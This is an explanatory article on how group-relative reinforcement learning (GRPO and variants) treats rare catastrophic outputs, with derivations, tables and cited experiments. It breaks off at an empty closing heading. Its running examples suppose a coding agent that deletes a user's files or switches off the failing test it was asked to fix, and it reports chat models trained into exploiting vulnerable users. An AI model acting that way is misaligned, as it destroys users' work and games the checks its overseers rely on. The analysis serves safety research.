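# How small-group reward statistics treat rare catastrophic outputs in reinforcement learning of language models

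## How group-relative training turns rewards into updates

Group-relative reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model by having it write several answers to the same prompt. A grader scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The best-known form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), dates from 2024 and was first used to teach a model to solve mathematics problems, where a wrong answer only loses a mark. Developers now use the same family of methods to train agents that run commands and edit files. These agents can fail in far more damaging ways, perhaps only once in a thousand attempts. How training responds to that one attempt depends on how the algorithm converts a reward into an update.

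### The policy gradient

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. Reinforcement learning treats this as a series of decisions. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the "policy" that chooses actions as the model. A rollout is one complete answer or, for an agent that uses tools, one complete episode. When the rollout ends, a grader gives it a single number, the reward. The grader may be another model trained on human preferences, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests.

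The aim is to raise the average reward. Write x for a prompt, y for a rollout, R(x, y) for its reward and θ for the model's adjustable parameters. The objective is

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

where E is the average over prompts and over the rollouts that the model would produce. Changing θ changes the probability π(y | x) of each rollout and leaves the rewards alone, so the gradient of J involves the gradient of π. Because ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, that gradient is again an average over the model's own rollouts:

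∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)].

This formula is the policy gradient. The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move θ to make rollout y more likely, and the reward sets the size and sign of the move. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which can be computed with an ordinary forward pass through the model. An agent's rollout also contains text from its environment, such as the output of a command, but the probabilities of that text do not depend on θ, so they contribute nothing to the gradient.

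The exact gradient is an average over all possible rollouts, which nobody can compute, so training estimates it by averaging over a few sampled ones. A rare rollout contributes to the exact gradient in proportion to its probability, but it contributes to the estimate only if it is sampled, and then it has the same weight as every other rollout in the sample.

### Why subtracting a baseline is harmless

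Small samples make the gradient noisy, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that sparse rewards make it noisier. The usual remedy, which goes back to Ronald Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm, is to subtract a reference value b, the baseline, from the reward R before multiplying. The difference R − b is the simplest form of the advantage, which determines how strongly an update makes a rollout more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative).

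The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the extra term averages to zero:

E[b · ∇ log π(y | x)] = b · Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The sums run over all rollouts y. The rollout probabilities add up to 1 for every θ, so their gradients add up to zero. Taking b outside the sum requires b to be the same for every y. The baseline b can therefore depend on the prompt, or on other rollouts drawn independently, but not on the rollout it is used to score.

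A toy example shows how much noise a baseline can remove. A model has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B, and the two answers are equally likely, so ∇ log π is +1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. A earns a reward of 11 and B earns 10. Without a baseline, a single sample gives a gradient of 5.5 for A or −5 for B. The average, 0.25, is correct, but half of all samples point the wrong way. With a baseline of b = 10.5, both answers give exactly 0.25. With b = 100, they give −44.5 and 45, which still average 0.25. A bad baseline therefore doesn't bias the update, but it can make any single update much less accurate.

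### How GRPO replaced the value model

The best baseline in common use estimates the reward that the model can expect from its current position. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for language models before GRPO, gets this estimate from a value model, a second network that learns alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, gave two reasons for removing the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it requires a lot of extra memory and computation. It also has to predict the reward at every token, but has little data to learn from because the grader usually scores only the finished answer. Shen and colleagues add that value models become numerically unstable when rewards are sparse or binary.

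GRPO estimates the baseline from the answers themselves. For each prompt the model samples a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁, …, r_G, and the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and the standard deviation of the G rewards in that group. This is the standardised advantage. In the basic version every token of the rollout receives the same value. If an agent takes forty sensible steps and one disastrous one, the algorithm pushes down all forty-one equally hard.

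Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question, on about 144,000 questions. Their seven-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. DeepSeek later used the method for its reasoning model R1, and much of the field adopted it. Groups have since become smaller, and Bay and Yearick (2026) give 8 or 16 rollouts as the convention in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

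GRPO also keeps PPO's clip, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the probability of a token, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. Neither changes the advantage. The clip has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the policy being updated is still identical to the one that generated the rollouts. Shao and colleagues made only one update per round of sampling. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, one update is also the default in TRL, an open-source training library, and leaving out the drift penalty has become common practice. The effect of an extreme reward is therefore best understood through the advantage.

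The DeepSeekMath paper does not specify whether the standard deviation divides the sum of squared deviations by G or by G − 1. Bay and Yearick use G, as do Shen and colleagues. The open-source library verl calls PyTorch's *torch.std*, which uses G − 1 by default, and then adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Using G − 1 multiplies every advantage by √((G − 1)/G), which makes it 6.5% smaller at G = 8 and 3.2% at G = 16. The factor is the same for every group of a given size, so it works like a slightly lower learning rate. The numbers below use G unless otherwise noted.

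### The leave-one-out baseline and the mean-only variant

The group mean appears to break the rule about baselines, because it includes the reward of the very rollout that it helps to score. The leave-one-out baseline avoids the problem. It is the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group:

bᵢ = (sum of all rewards except rᵢ) / (G − 1).

Given the prompt, bᵢ is independent of rollout i, so the advantage rᵢ − bᵢ gives the exact gradient in expectation. Bay and Yearick prove in two lines that the group mean comes to nearly the same thing. The sum of all G rewards is rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ. Dividing by G gives the group mean, and subtracting that from rᵢ leaves

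rᵢ − mean(r) = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ).

Including a rollout in its own baseline therefore only scales every advantage by the same factor, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. Multiplying the learning rate by 8/7 compensates exactly. This holds for any rewards, including extreme ones.

No fixed learning rate can absorb the division by the standard deviation, because the standard deviation varies from group to group and depends on the rewards, including the one being scored. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected that this division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, where the rewards hardly vary. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the plain difference rᵢ − mean(r) as the advantage. It also removes a separate division by response length, which penalized long bad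 answers less per token than short bad ones. Only the change to the advantage matters here, and "mean-only variant" will mean any group method that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Both verl and TRL offer it as an option.

To compare the rules on an ordinary group, suppose six of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0. The mean is then 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

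| Rule | Advantage of each good answer | Advantage of each poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +0.286 | −0.857 |
| Mean-only | +0.250 | −0.750 |
| GRPO, dividing by G inside the standard deviation | +0.577 | −1.732 |
| GRPO, dividing by G − 1 | +0.540 | −1.620 |

All four rules give each answer's advantage the same sign, and within each row a poor answer's advantage is three times as large in magnitude as a good one's. Within this one group, the division changes only the overall scale. The eight advantages in every row add up to zero.

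### A rare catastrophe, in numbers

A rare catastrophic output has a low probability in any one rollout and causes severe or irreversible harm. For example, a coding agent might delete the user's files while trying to fix a failing test. The task is benign and nearly every attempt ends harmlessly, but no later good work can restore the files. A rare arithmetic slip doesn't qualify because the harm is too small. Neither does an agent that deletes files in a third of its attempts, because the failure is common and its developers would find it within minutes.

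The catastrophe rate q is the probability that one rollout on a given prompt is catastrophic. It depends on the model as well as the prompt, so it changes during training. The developer chooses the penalty D, which is the size of the negative reward for a catastrophic rollout.

The calculations below use one example with group size G = 8. A good answer earns 1, a poor answer earns 0 and a catastrophe earns −D, with D = 100. Catastrophes occur at a rate of q = 1/1000, so a million such tasks in deployment would produce about a thousand of them. The example assumes that the grader recognises every catastrophe, which favours the training method because real graders miss some.

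With these values, catastrophes lower the average reward by qD = 0.1 per rollout. Replacing every catastrophe with a merely poor answer would therefore raise the average as much as turning poor answers into good ones in a tenth of all rollouts. The exact policy gradient would reflect an incentive of that size. Training, however, uses eight rollouts at a time and computes its statistics from those same eight. The resulting update can differ from the exact gradient for several unrelated reasons, which four questions help separate.

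If none of the eight rollouts is catastrophic, the penalty does not affect that group's update, however large D is. If all eight also earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group is "silent", meaning the model learns nothing from it.

A reward of −100 is included in the group mean, the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the other seven rewards, so it also changes the advantages of rollouts whose outputs were fine.

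GRPO also uses the same −100 to compute the standard deviation it divides by, so a larger penalty produces a larger divisor.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that two models can have the same mean reward but very different chances of a rare outcome. They study rare successes, but the same arithmetic applies to harm. If a good answer scores 1, a poor one 0 and a catastrophe −100, a model that answers well 80% of the time and never causes a catastrophe has a mean reward of 0.8. So does a model that answers well 90% of the time and causes a catastrophe once in a thousand rollouts. An algorithm that maximizes mean reward would not favor the safe model, even if it estimated the mean perfectly.

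## How often a group contains a catastrophic output

Each of the G rollouts in a group avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − q. The model draws the rollouts independently, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − q)^G, and the chance that a group contains at least one catastrophe is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^G.

When Gq is far below 1, this probability is almost exactly Gq. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses the same approximation for correct answers so rare that most groups contain none.

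| Catastrophe rate q | G = 8 | G = 32 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 57% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1/100 | 7.7% | 27.5% | 72% |
| 1/1000 | 0.80% | 3.2% | 12% |
| 1/10,000 | 0.080% | 0.32% | 1.3% |
| 1/100,000 | 0.0080% | 0.032% | 0.13% |

In the running example (q = 1/1000 and G = 8), a group has a 0.8% chance of containing a catastrophic output, or about one in every 125 groups sampled for that prompt. When a catastrophic output appears, it is nearly always the only one in its group.

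Larger groups are more likely to contain a catastrophic output only because they have more rollouts. If each rollout has a probability q = 1/1000 of being catastrophic, four groups of 8 together have the same 3.2% chance of containing at least one catastrophic output as one group of 32. For a 95% chance, training needs about 3/q rollouts, which is 3,000 at q = 1/1000 and 300,000 at q = 1/100,000.

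A single update usually covers many prompts, which raises the chance of sampling a catastrophic output if many of those prompts can produce one. With 128 prompts, eight rollouts each and q = 1/1000 on every prompt, 64% of updates would include at least one catastrophic output. If only one prompt in a hundred could produce one, the figure would fall to about 1%.

### Silent groups and their filtering

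A group without a catastrophe can still teach the model to prefer good answers to poor ones. It is silent only if all its rewards are equal. For a binary reward that each rollout earns with probability p,

P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If the grader scores only safety, p is 1 − q, and in 99.2% of groups in the running example every output gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero. This can also happen when harm is frequent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained models on harmful requests with a safe-or-unsafe reward and found that half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. GRPO gives these groups zero advantages, just as it does entirely safe ones.

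Silent groups are also common in ordinary training. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts. At G = 8, 44% of groups would be silent, and at G = 64, 17% would still be silent. They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, and the silent share rose toward 100% as the simulated model mastered them. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed a similar decline in signal during safety training. The reward levelled off near its maximum of 1.0 after about 100 steps, and the policy-gradient loss shrank sharply.

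Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026), in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that accepts images, to answer multiple-choice questions about driving scenes, with eight rollouts per question. Over 500 updates, the logged reward rose from the lowest possible score to the highest, and the share of groups with zero variance, which give no training signal, reached 1.00. That share covers only the questions sampled at the logged steps. The trained model still got a quarter of the 5,519 test questions wrong, so it had much left to learn when the signal disappeared.

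The same model improved by 5.9 percentage points on routine perception and prediction but lost 1.8 points on predicting hazards. Rickesh and colleagues conclude that training improved the model on common cases by making it worse on rare dangerous ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the loss is a net 12 answers out of 659 in one of thirteen categories, which could easily be chance, and accuracy rose in the other four safety-critical categories. They propose a larger reward weight for hazard questions, but this would not help when all eight answers in a group receive the same reward, because the weighted rewards would still be equal and give no learning signal.

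*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. The number of useful groups per update therefore stays constant, while the amount of sampling varies. In the paper's experiment, training reached the same performance faster with this filter.

With a safety-only reward and q = 1/1000, the filter would discard 99.2% of groups. Filling a batch of 64 groups would take about 8,000 groups, or 64,000 rollouts. Every group it kept would contain a catastrophic output, so the update would stay strong as q fell, but the number of rollouts needed to fill a batch would grow in proportion to 1/q.

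The filter is much less selective when the reward also measures quality. If the model answers well 80% of the time, 83% of groups pass the filter because they mix good and poor answers. Filtering then raises the share of groups that contain a catastrophic output only from 0.80% to 0.96%.

The filter's implementation can determine whether training uses a group with a catastrophe. The *DAPO* paper filters groups by accuracy, whereas NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes code that keeps any group whose reward standard deviation is above zero. A group of seven poor answers and one catastrophe has zero accuracy but unequal rewards, so the accuracy rule would discard it, along with the penalty, while the standard-deviation rule would keep it. If the model answers a prompt well only 20% of the time, about a fifth of the groups with a catastrophe have this makeup.

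*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that *DAPO*'s fixed group size leads it to discard very hard and very easy prompts, which biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty. A prompt that produces a catastrophic output once in a thousand samples counts as very easy. The paper proposes sampling more answers to the harder prompts, which would not help here because finding rare harm requires more sampling on prompts that look solved.

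### Why the signal fades as training succeeds

A toy derivation shows how quickly the training signal weakens as catastrophes become rarer. Suppose the model has a single parameter θ, the log-odds of a catastrophe. The factor ∇ log π is then 1 − q for a catastrophic rollout and −q for any other. Suppose also that a lone catastrophe always receives an advantage of −a, while the other G − 1 rollouts share +a equally. The group's average push on θ is

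[−a(1 − q) − aq] / G = −a/G.

A group contains a catastrophe with probability of about Gq, so the expected push per group is about −aq. With a learning rate of η, θ changes by −ηaq per step on average. A small change in log-odds changes q by about q times as much, which gives

Δq ≈ −ηa · q².

One factor of q comes from the chance of sampling a catastrophe, and the other from the way log-odds translate into probability. Treating the steps as continuous time t gives

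1/q(t) = 1/q(0) + ηa · t.

The catastrophe rate q therefore declines like 1/t. If ηa = 1, reducing q from 1/1000 to 1/10,000 takes 9,000 steps, and reducing it to 1/100,000 takes another 90,000. Under exponential decline, both reductions would take equally long. Each sampled catastrophe cuts q by about the same percentage, but the wait for the next one grows in proportion to 1/q.

The assumption of a fixed-size advantage fits GRPO. For a binary reward, Bay and Yearick's exact formula for the expected update reduces to q√(G − 1) when q is small, so a = √(G − 1). A larger advantage would speed up the decline without changing its form.

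Larger groups would not remove the slowdown, because it occurs even when training uses the exact gradient. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied a policy that chooses from a finite set of actions, using a softmax function to turn the actions' scores, called logits, into probabilities. They proved that with exact gradients the shortfall in expected reward shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, and that no better rate is possible in general. The gradient on an action's logit equals the action's probability times its advantage, so a rare action receives a small gradient however precisely training measures it. Adding a bonus for varied output makes convergence exponential, but the policy it converges to still gives every action some probability.

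d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, give a bound that also covers sampled groups. Their subject is "modes", meaning distinct kinds of answer, each with its own logit. If a mode has probability π and no advantage exceeds B in absolute value, the expected absolute size of the gradient g on that mode's logit satisfies

E|g| ≤ 2Bπ(1 − π).

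In the proof, each rollout contributes its advantage multiplied by 1 − π if it belongs to the mode and by −π if it doesn't. The average absolute value of this multiplier is π(1 − π) + (1 − π)π = 2π(1 − π), so the bound is 2π(1 − π)B, or about 0.002B at π = 1/1000. A larger penalty may raise B, but for any fixed B the signal approaches zero as the mode's probability does. d'Aliberti and colleagues wrote the lemma for rare correct solutions, but the proof doesn't depend on whether the mode is correct, so it also applies to harmful modes.

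In real training, unlike in these models, common optimisers rescale gradients and carry over momentum from earlier steps, so parameters can keep moving when a batch provides no signal. *ANCORA* (2026) identifies this drift as one cause of collapse in a setting where at most about 3% of groups provide a learning signal. The 1/t curve therefore approximates the direct effect of the penalty but does not predict how a particular model will behave.

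### Active groups that miss the rare case

A group that is not silent is active. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often an active group misses a rare kind of correct answer. If a correct answer of any kind has probability μ and the rare kind has probability τ, then

P(active, rare kind missed) = (1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G.

The first term is the chance that no rollout is of the rare kind. The other two remove the silent cases, in which every rollout is an ordinary correct answer or every rollout is wrong. The result peaks at intermediate group sizes. It is low for very small groups because they are often silent, and for very large groups because they usually include a rollout of the rare kind.

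Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The model solved 75.0% of mathematics problems at least once in 256 attempts after training with G = 2, 64.1% with G = 8 and 70.1% with G = 32. Accuracy on a single attempt rose with group size, from 36.2% at G = 2 to 39.2% at G = 32. Correct solutions that the original model rarely produced lost the most likelihood at G = 8. They present this as qualitative agreement only, because the formula does not predict which group size will be worst.

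The counting carries over to catastrophes, which are a rare kind of low-scoring answer. If g is the probability of a good answer, then

P(active, no catastrophe) = (1 − q)^G − g^G − (1 − g − q)^G.

With g = 0.8 and q = 1/1000, the share of groups that train the model on answer quality but contain no catastrophic output is 32% at G = 2, 82% at G = 8 and 96% at G = 16. It peaks at 97% near G = 24, then falls to 88% at G = 128 and 36% at G = 1,024. At conventional group sizes, most groups on this prompt therefore train the model on answer quality without any evidence about the catastrophe.

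The chance that a group contains a catastrophic output always rises with the group size G. A very small group can be an advantage for rare correct answers, because the model changes less and so loses fewer of them, but this does not apply to catastrophes. A group of two misses nearly all of them, and the formula gives it a low number only because it so often produces no learning signal.

However, modest increases in G may have little effect. When d'Aliberti and colleagues raised G from 16 to 24 in training on puzzles with several correct solutions, the share of updates with both right and wrong answers rose only from 16.1% to 18.5%.

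### How unsampled outputs change anyway

Training can make a catastrophic answer more or less likely without ever sampling one. Suppose the model has one logit each for good, poor and catastrophic answers. Training on a group with only good and poor answers raises the good logit and lowers the poor logit by the same amount, because the advantages add up to zero. The catastrophic logit doesn't change, but the probability of a catastrophic answer does, because the three probabilities must add up to 1.

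If 80% of answers are good at the start and q is 1 in 1,000, training that reduces poor answers from 20% to 2% also reduces q to about 1 in 2,900, even if no catastrophe is sampled. If only 20% of answers are good at the start, q first rises because some of the probability taken from poor answers goes to catastrophes. It peaks at about 1 in 800, when good and poor answers are equally likely, and returns to 1 in 1,000 only when good answers reach about 80%.

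*BroRL* (2025) finds a similar dependence on the batch in a related softmax model. The update lowers the logits of unsampled actions when the probability-weighted sum of the sampled rewards is positive, and raises them when the sum is negative.

A language model also has no separate logit for each complete answer. The same parameters produce all its answers, so training on one prompt can change its behaviour on another. Liu and colleagues found that safety training made models refuse more harmless requests. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, ordinary GRPO reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses from 38.2% to 32.6% on HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, but raised it from 8.3% to 32.0% on another set, StrongREJECT. The three other models they trained improved on both sets, so the rise is not a general result, but it shows that safety training can have large, harmful side effects.

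A model can therefore unlearn a catastrophic output without sampling it. But any change in q is then a by-product of whatever else training rewards, so a developer cannot count on q falling.

### When rarity protects

Some graders reward harm by mistake. Rarity is then useful, because training cannot directly reinforce an output that the model never samples.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, used GRPO with five rollouts per prompt to train 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A second model played the users and scored the replies. Half of the simulated users preferred replies that suited their short-term wishes, such as encouragement to keep using drugs. In a therapy setting, larger chat models learned much less of this behaviour than smaller ones, but two seven-billion-parameter models without safety training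 became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training, not size, protected the larger chat models by making harmful replies unlikely to appear among the rollouts.

By contrast, an earlier experiment drew 160 rollouts, one per prompt, and trained on the ten best and ten worst. An unusual harmful reply could enter training if it scored well against the other 159, whereas in GRPO it has to appear among the five answers to its own prompt.

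The evidence for the buffer is indirect, since it comes from two models without safety training in one setting. In two other settings, general advice and political questions, the larger chat models became more harmful than the smaller ones. Testing before training did not reveal which models were at risk. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, began the therapy setting with no measurable tendency to exploit vulnerable users. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for the first half of training, then changed sharply and ended up more harmful than the two smaller Qwen models.

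## How a catastrophe moves the group mean

When a group contains a catastrophic output, the reward of −100 lowers the baseline for the other seven rollouts. The effect is easiest to see before dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages in this section are rᵢ − mean(r).

Take the ordinary group from earlier, with six good answers and two poor ones, and turn one of the poor answers into a catastrophe.

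| | Six good, two poor | Six good, one poor, one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.75 | −11.75 |
| Advantage of each good answer | +0.25 | +12.75 |
| Advantage of each poor answer | −0.75 | +11.75 |
| Advantage of the catastrophe | none present | −88.25 |

Replacing a reward of 0 with −D lowers the mean by D/G, which is 12.5 here, and raises every other answer's advantage by the same amount. The remaining poor answer was below average and is now far above it, so the update makes it more likely. A poor answer gets a positive advantage as soon as D exceeds the number of good answers in the group, so even a penalty of 7 would be enough here.

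A good answer's advantage is still one point higher than a poor answer's, but the update may favor poor answers if the group contains more of them. Suppose again that the model has one logit each for good, poor and catastrophic answers. Because the advantages add up to zero, the update changes each logit in proportion to the total advantage of that kind of answer. In a group with six poor answers, one good answer and one catastrophe, the poor answers have a total advantage of 74.25 and the good answer has an advantage of 13.375. The update makes catastrophes less likely, but it also makes poor answers more likely relative to good ones.

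### A severe harm can hide a lesser one

The same shift in the mean can give a harmful output a positive advantage. Suppose a coding agent scores −100 for deleting the user's files, −10 for switching off the failing test it was asked to fix, and +1 for a good answer. A group with one rollout of each harmful kind and six good answers has a total reward of −104 and a mean of −13. The deletion gets an advantage of −87, each good answer gets +14, and the rollout that switched off the test gets +3, so training makes that rollout more likely. If the group had contained a seventh good answer instead of the deletion, switching off the test would have received an advantage of about −9.6.

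A leave-one-out baseline does not fix this, because the other seven rewards still include the −100. Their mean is −13.4, so the advantage becomes +3.4. As *Le Critique* (2026) also notes, the two baselines give advantages that differ only by a constant factor, so switching between them cannot change the sign of an advantage.

If all the other answers are good, a lesser harm with penalty d gets a positive advantage whenever

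d < (D − (G − 2)) / (G − 1).

For D = 100, the limit is 13.4 at G = 8 and 5.7 at G = 16. In a group of 16 with fourteen good answers, the rollout scored −10 would be past the limit and get an advantage of −4, which at least has the right sign.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same reversal in training without catastrophes. When a grader gives partial credit, a wrong answer gets a positive advantage if it is less bad than the rest of its group, which is common on hard problems. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that some unsafe answers can get positive advantages when rewards within a group differ. They add training on written safe answers, because comparing unsafe answers cannot show the model what a safe one looks like.

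*CoRPO* fixes this by keeping the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct. With a floor of 0 in the example above, the advantages would be −100, −10 and +1, and the reversal would disappear. The floor slightly biases the update, because the group mean includes the reward being scored and the floor changes that mean in only some groups. Applying the floor to the leave-one-out baseline would avoid the bias, because the floored value would still depend only on the other rollouts.

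Garg and colleagues tested their version on Qwen3-8B, which they trained to rate candidate solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Their version did better than GRPO on the subject the model had not trained on. They did not test it on rare harms.

### Why the average update is still right

The +3 looks like a plain error, but it has a sensible origin. Subtracting the group mean is the same as comparing a rollout with every member of its group and averaging the differences:

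rᵢ − mean(r) = (1/G) · Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ).

The rollout that switched off the test scored 90 more than the one that deleted the user's files and 11 less than each of the six good answers. These differences sum to 90 − 66 = 24, and dividing by the group size of 8 puts the rollout 3 above the group mean. Switching off a test is much better than deleting the user's files, and in this group that one comparison outweighs the six comparisons with good answers.

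Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use this pairwise form to defend the method. Up to the constant factor, they write the gradient estimate as the average, over all pairs of rollouts in the group, of

½ (∇ log π(yᵢ) − ∇ log π(yⱼ)) · (rᵢ − rⱼ).

Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. Each term makes the better rollout of a pair more likely relative to the worse one, and its expected value is the true policy gradient. The average over pairs therefore has the same expected value, whatever the rewards.

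The −10 rollout shows how the errors cancel on average. Suppose one in a thousand of the other answers is catastrophic and the rest are good. A rollout scored −10 then has about a 0.7% chance of sharing its group with a catastrophe, which makes its advantage +3. Otherwise its advantage is −9.625. The average is −9.54. The expected reward of another rollout is 0.899, so the true advantage is −10.899, and seven-eighths of that is also −9.54. Over many groups, training therefore discourages switching off tests as strongly as it should. The occasional +3 adds variance (scatter around the right value) but no bias (error in the average).

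### When variance matters

Scatter is harmless only if training averages over enough groups. If the model answers well 80% of the time, the expected reward in the running example is 0.7. A group without a catastrophe has a mean of about 0.8, so its baseline is typically 0.1 too high, while a group with one has a mean of about −11.8, which is 12.5 too low. Training therefore gives ordinary answers slightly too little credit in 124 groups out of 125 and offsets this by giving them far too much in the remaining group.

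How closely a run matches the average depends on how many catastrophic groups it contains. A run of 100 groups has a 45% chance of containing none. A run of 1,000 groups contains eight on average, but the actual number typically differs from that by about a third. Reducing the typical deviation to 10% takes about 100 catastrophic groups, which requires about 100,000 rollouts.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the error of the group-mean estimate approaches that of an ideal method that knows the expected reward exactly. The extra error shrinks with the square of the group size, and they consider it negligible at G = 64. The proof assumes bounded rewards, and their example ranges from 0 to 2. A reward of −100 is also bounded, but it makes the extra error much larger. In the running example, catastrophes raise the variance of a single reward from 0.16 to 10.3. It then takes about 515 rollouts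 to estimate the mean as precisely as eight would without catastrophes. Even the ideal method would still have error from random variation in how often catastrophes appear.

The guarantee also applies only to a fixed policy. Each update changes the model, so the groups that should correct an error are sampled from a different policy than the one that produced the error. Training code often caps the size of the gradient, which shrinks the rare large updates but not the frequent small ones, so the two no longer balance exactly.

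Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that a baseline can do lasting damage even when the average update is correct. If the baseline is too low, most sampled actions get a positive advantage, so the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, good or bad. They call this "committal" behaviour. In one experiment, an algorithm chose between options with rewards of 1 and 0, with the baseline fixed at −1. They ran it 100 times at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse option, from the smallest step size to the largest. In another experiment, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared two baselines that gave gradients of equal variance. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best option, while every run with the higher baseline found the best.

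These experiments used natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled action and so takes very large steps on rare actions. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient converges on the two-option problem. Their baseline was also too low at every step, whereas a catastrophe lowers it sharply in one group out of 125. The experiments therefore show that a low baseline can cause lasting harm, but not how much harm to expect in language-model training. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports the same explanation. It reports that using the true expected reward as the baseline can make natural policy gradient converge to the best policy, and that making updates less committal may matter more than reducing variance.

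The closest evidence from language models is in *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026), which studies advantages with the wrong sign. Kim trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with eight rollouts per question and deliberately reversed the sign of some advantages. Reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%. In the running example, only about 0.14% of rollouts are poor answers that share a group with a catastrophe. But each of those has an advantage of nearly +12 instead of the correct −0.7, whereas Kim's reversals changed only the sign. The experiment shows that advantages with the wrong sign harm training, but it does not measure the harm from a few very large ones.

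Kim also measured how often wrong signs arise naturally by comparing small groups with a reference of 128 rollouts. Wrong signs were most common in groups of two and four. A 128-rollout reference suits mathematics problems, but at q = 1/1000 it would contain no catastrophe 88% of the time. Kim's remedy is a median baseline, discussed below with the other robust statistics.

### The bias among non-silent groups

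Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, appear to contradict the defence, but their theorem concerns only groups that are not silent. Rewards are 0 or 1, each rollout succeeds with probability p, and p̂ is the share of successes in the group. The estimated advantage is Â = r − p̂, and the true advantage is A = r − p. For any group size of at least two, the average error among non-silent groups,

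E[Â − A | not silent],

is negative if p is below 1/2, zero if p equals 1/2 and positive if p is above 1/2. Over all groups, silent ones included, the average error is zero for every p, as Yang and colleagues state outright.

The cause is selection. On an easy prompt, most silent groups consist entirely of successes. Leaving them out lowers the average group mean below p, which makes the estimated advantages too high. For a failure this means too small a penalty. Its average advantage among non-silent groups is

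E[Â | failure, not silent] = −(G − 1)p / (G · [1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)]).

When failures are very rare, p is close to 1 and the expression approaches −(G − 1)/G. With G = 8 that is −7/8, while the true value is close to −1, so the failure receives about 87.5% of the penalty it should, a modest shortfall.

In a group of eight, subtracting the group mean instead of the leave-one-out baseline scales every output's advantage by 7/8, which the learning rate can absorb. Selection adds almost nothing to this effect, because a group that contains a rare failure almost always contains successes too, so it rarely produces no gradient.

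Selection has a much larger effect on the successes. At p = 0.999, a success in a non-silent group gets an average advantage of 0.125, although its true advantage is 0.001. The silent groups, where a success gets zero, lower the overall average. They contribute nothing to the gradient, so leaving them out divides the prompt's expected gradient by the share of groups that are not silent. A filter like *DAPO*'s therefore gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight per group kept, but the mean-centred update on each prompt still has the correct direction on average.

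Yang and colleagues checked for the error on real problems from two mathematics datasets. From each dataset, they took 50 prompts on which a model had failed exactly once in eight attempts, then sampled 128 answers to each prompt. On 12 prompts from one dataset and 21 from the other, the model failed less than one time in eight, so the original failure had received too small a penalty. On most prompts, however, the model failed at least one time in eight, and the penalty was about right or too large.

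### A correction based on prompt difficulty

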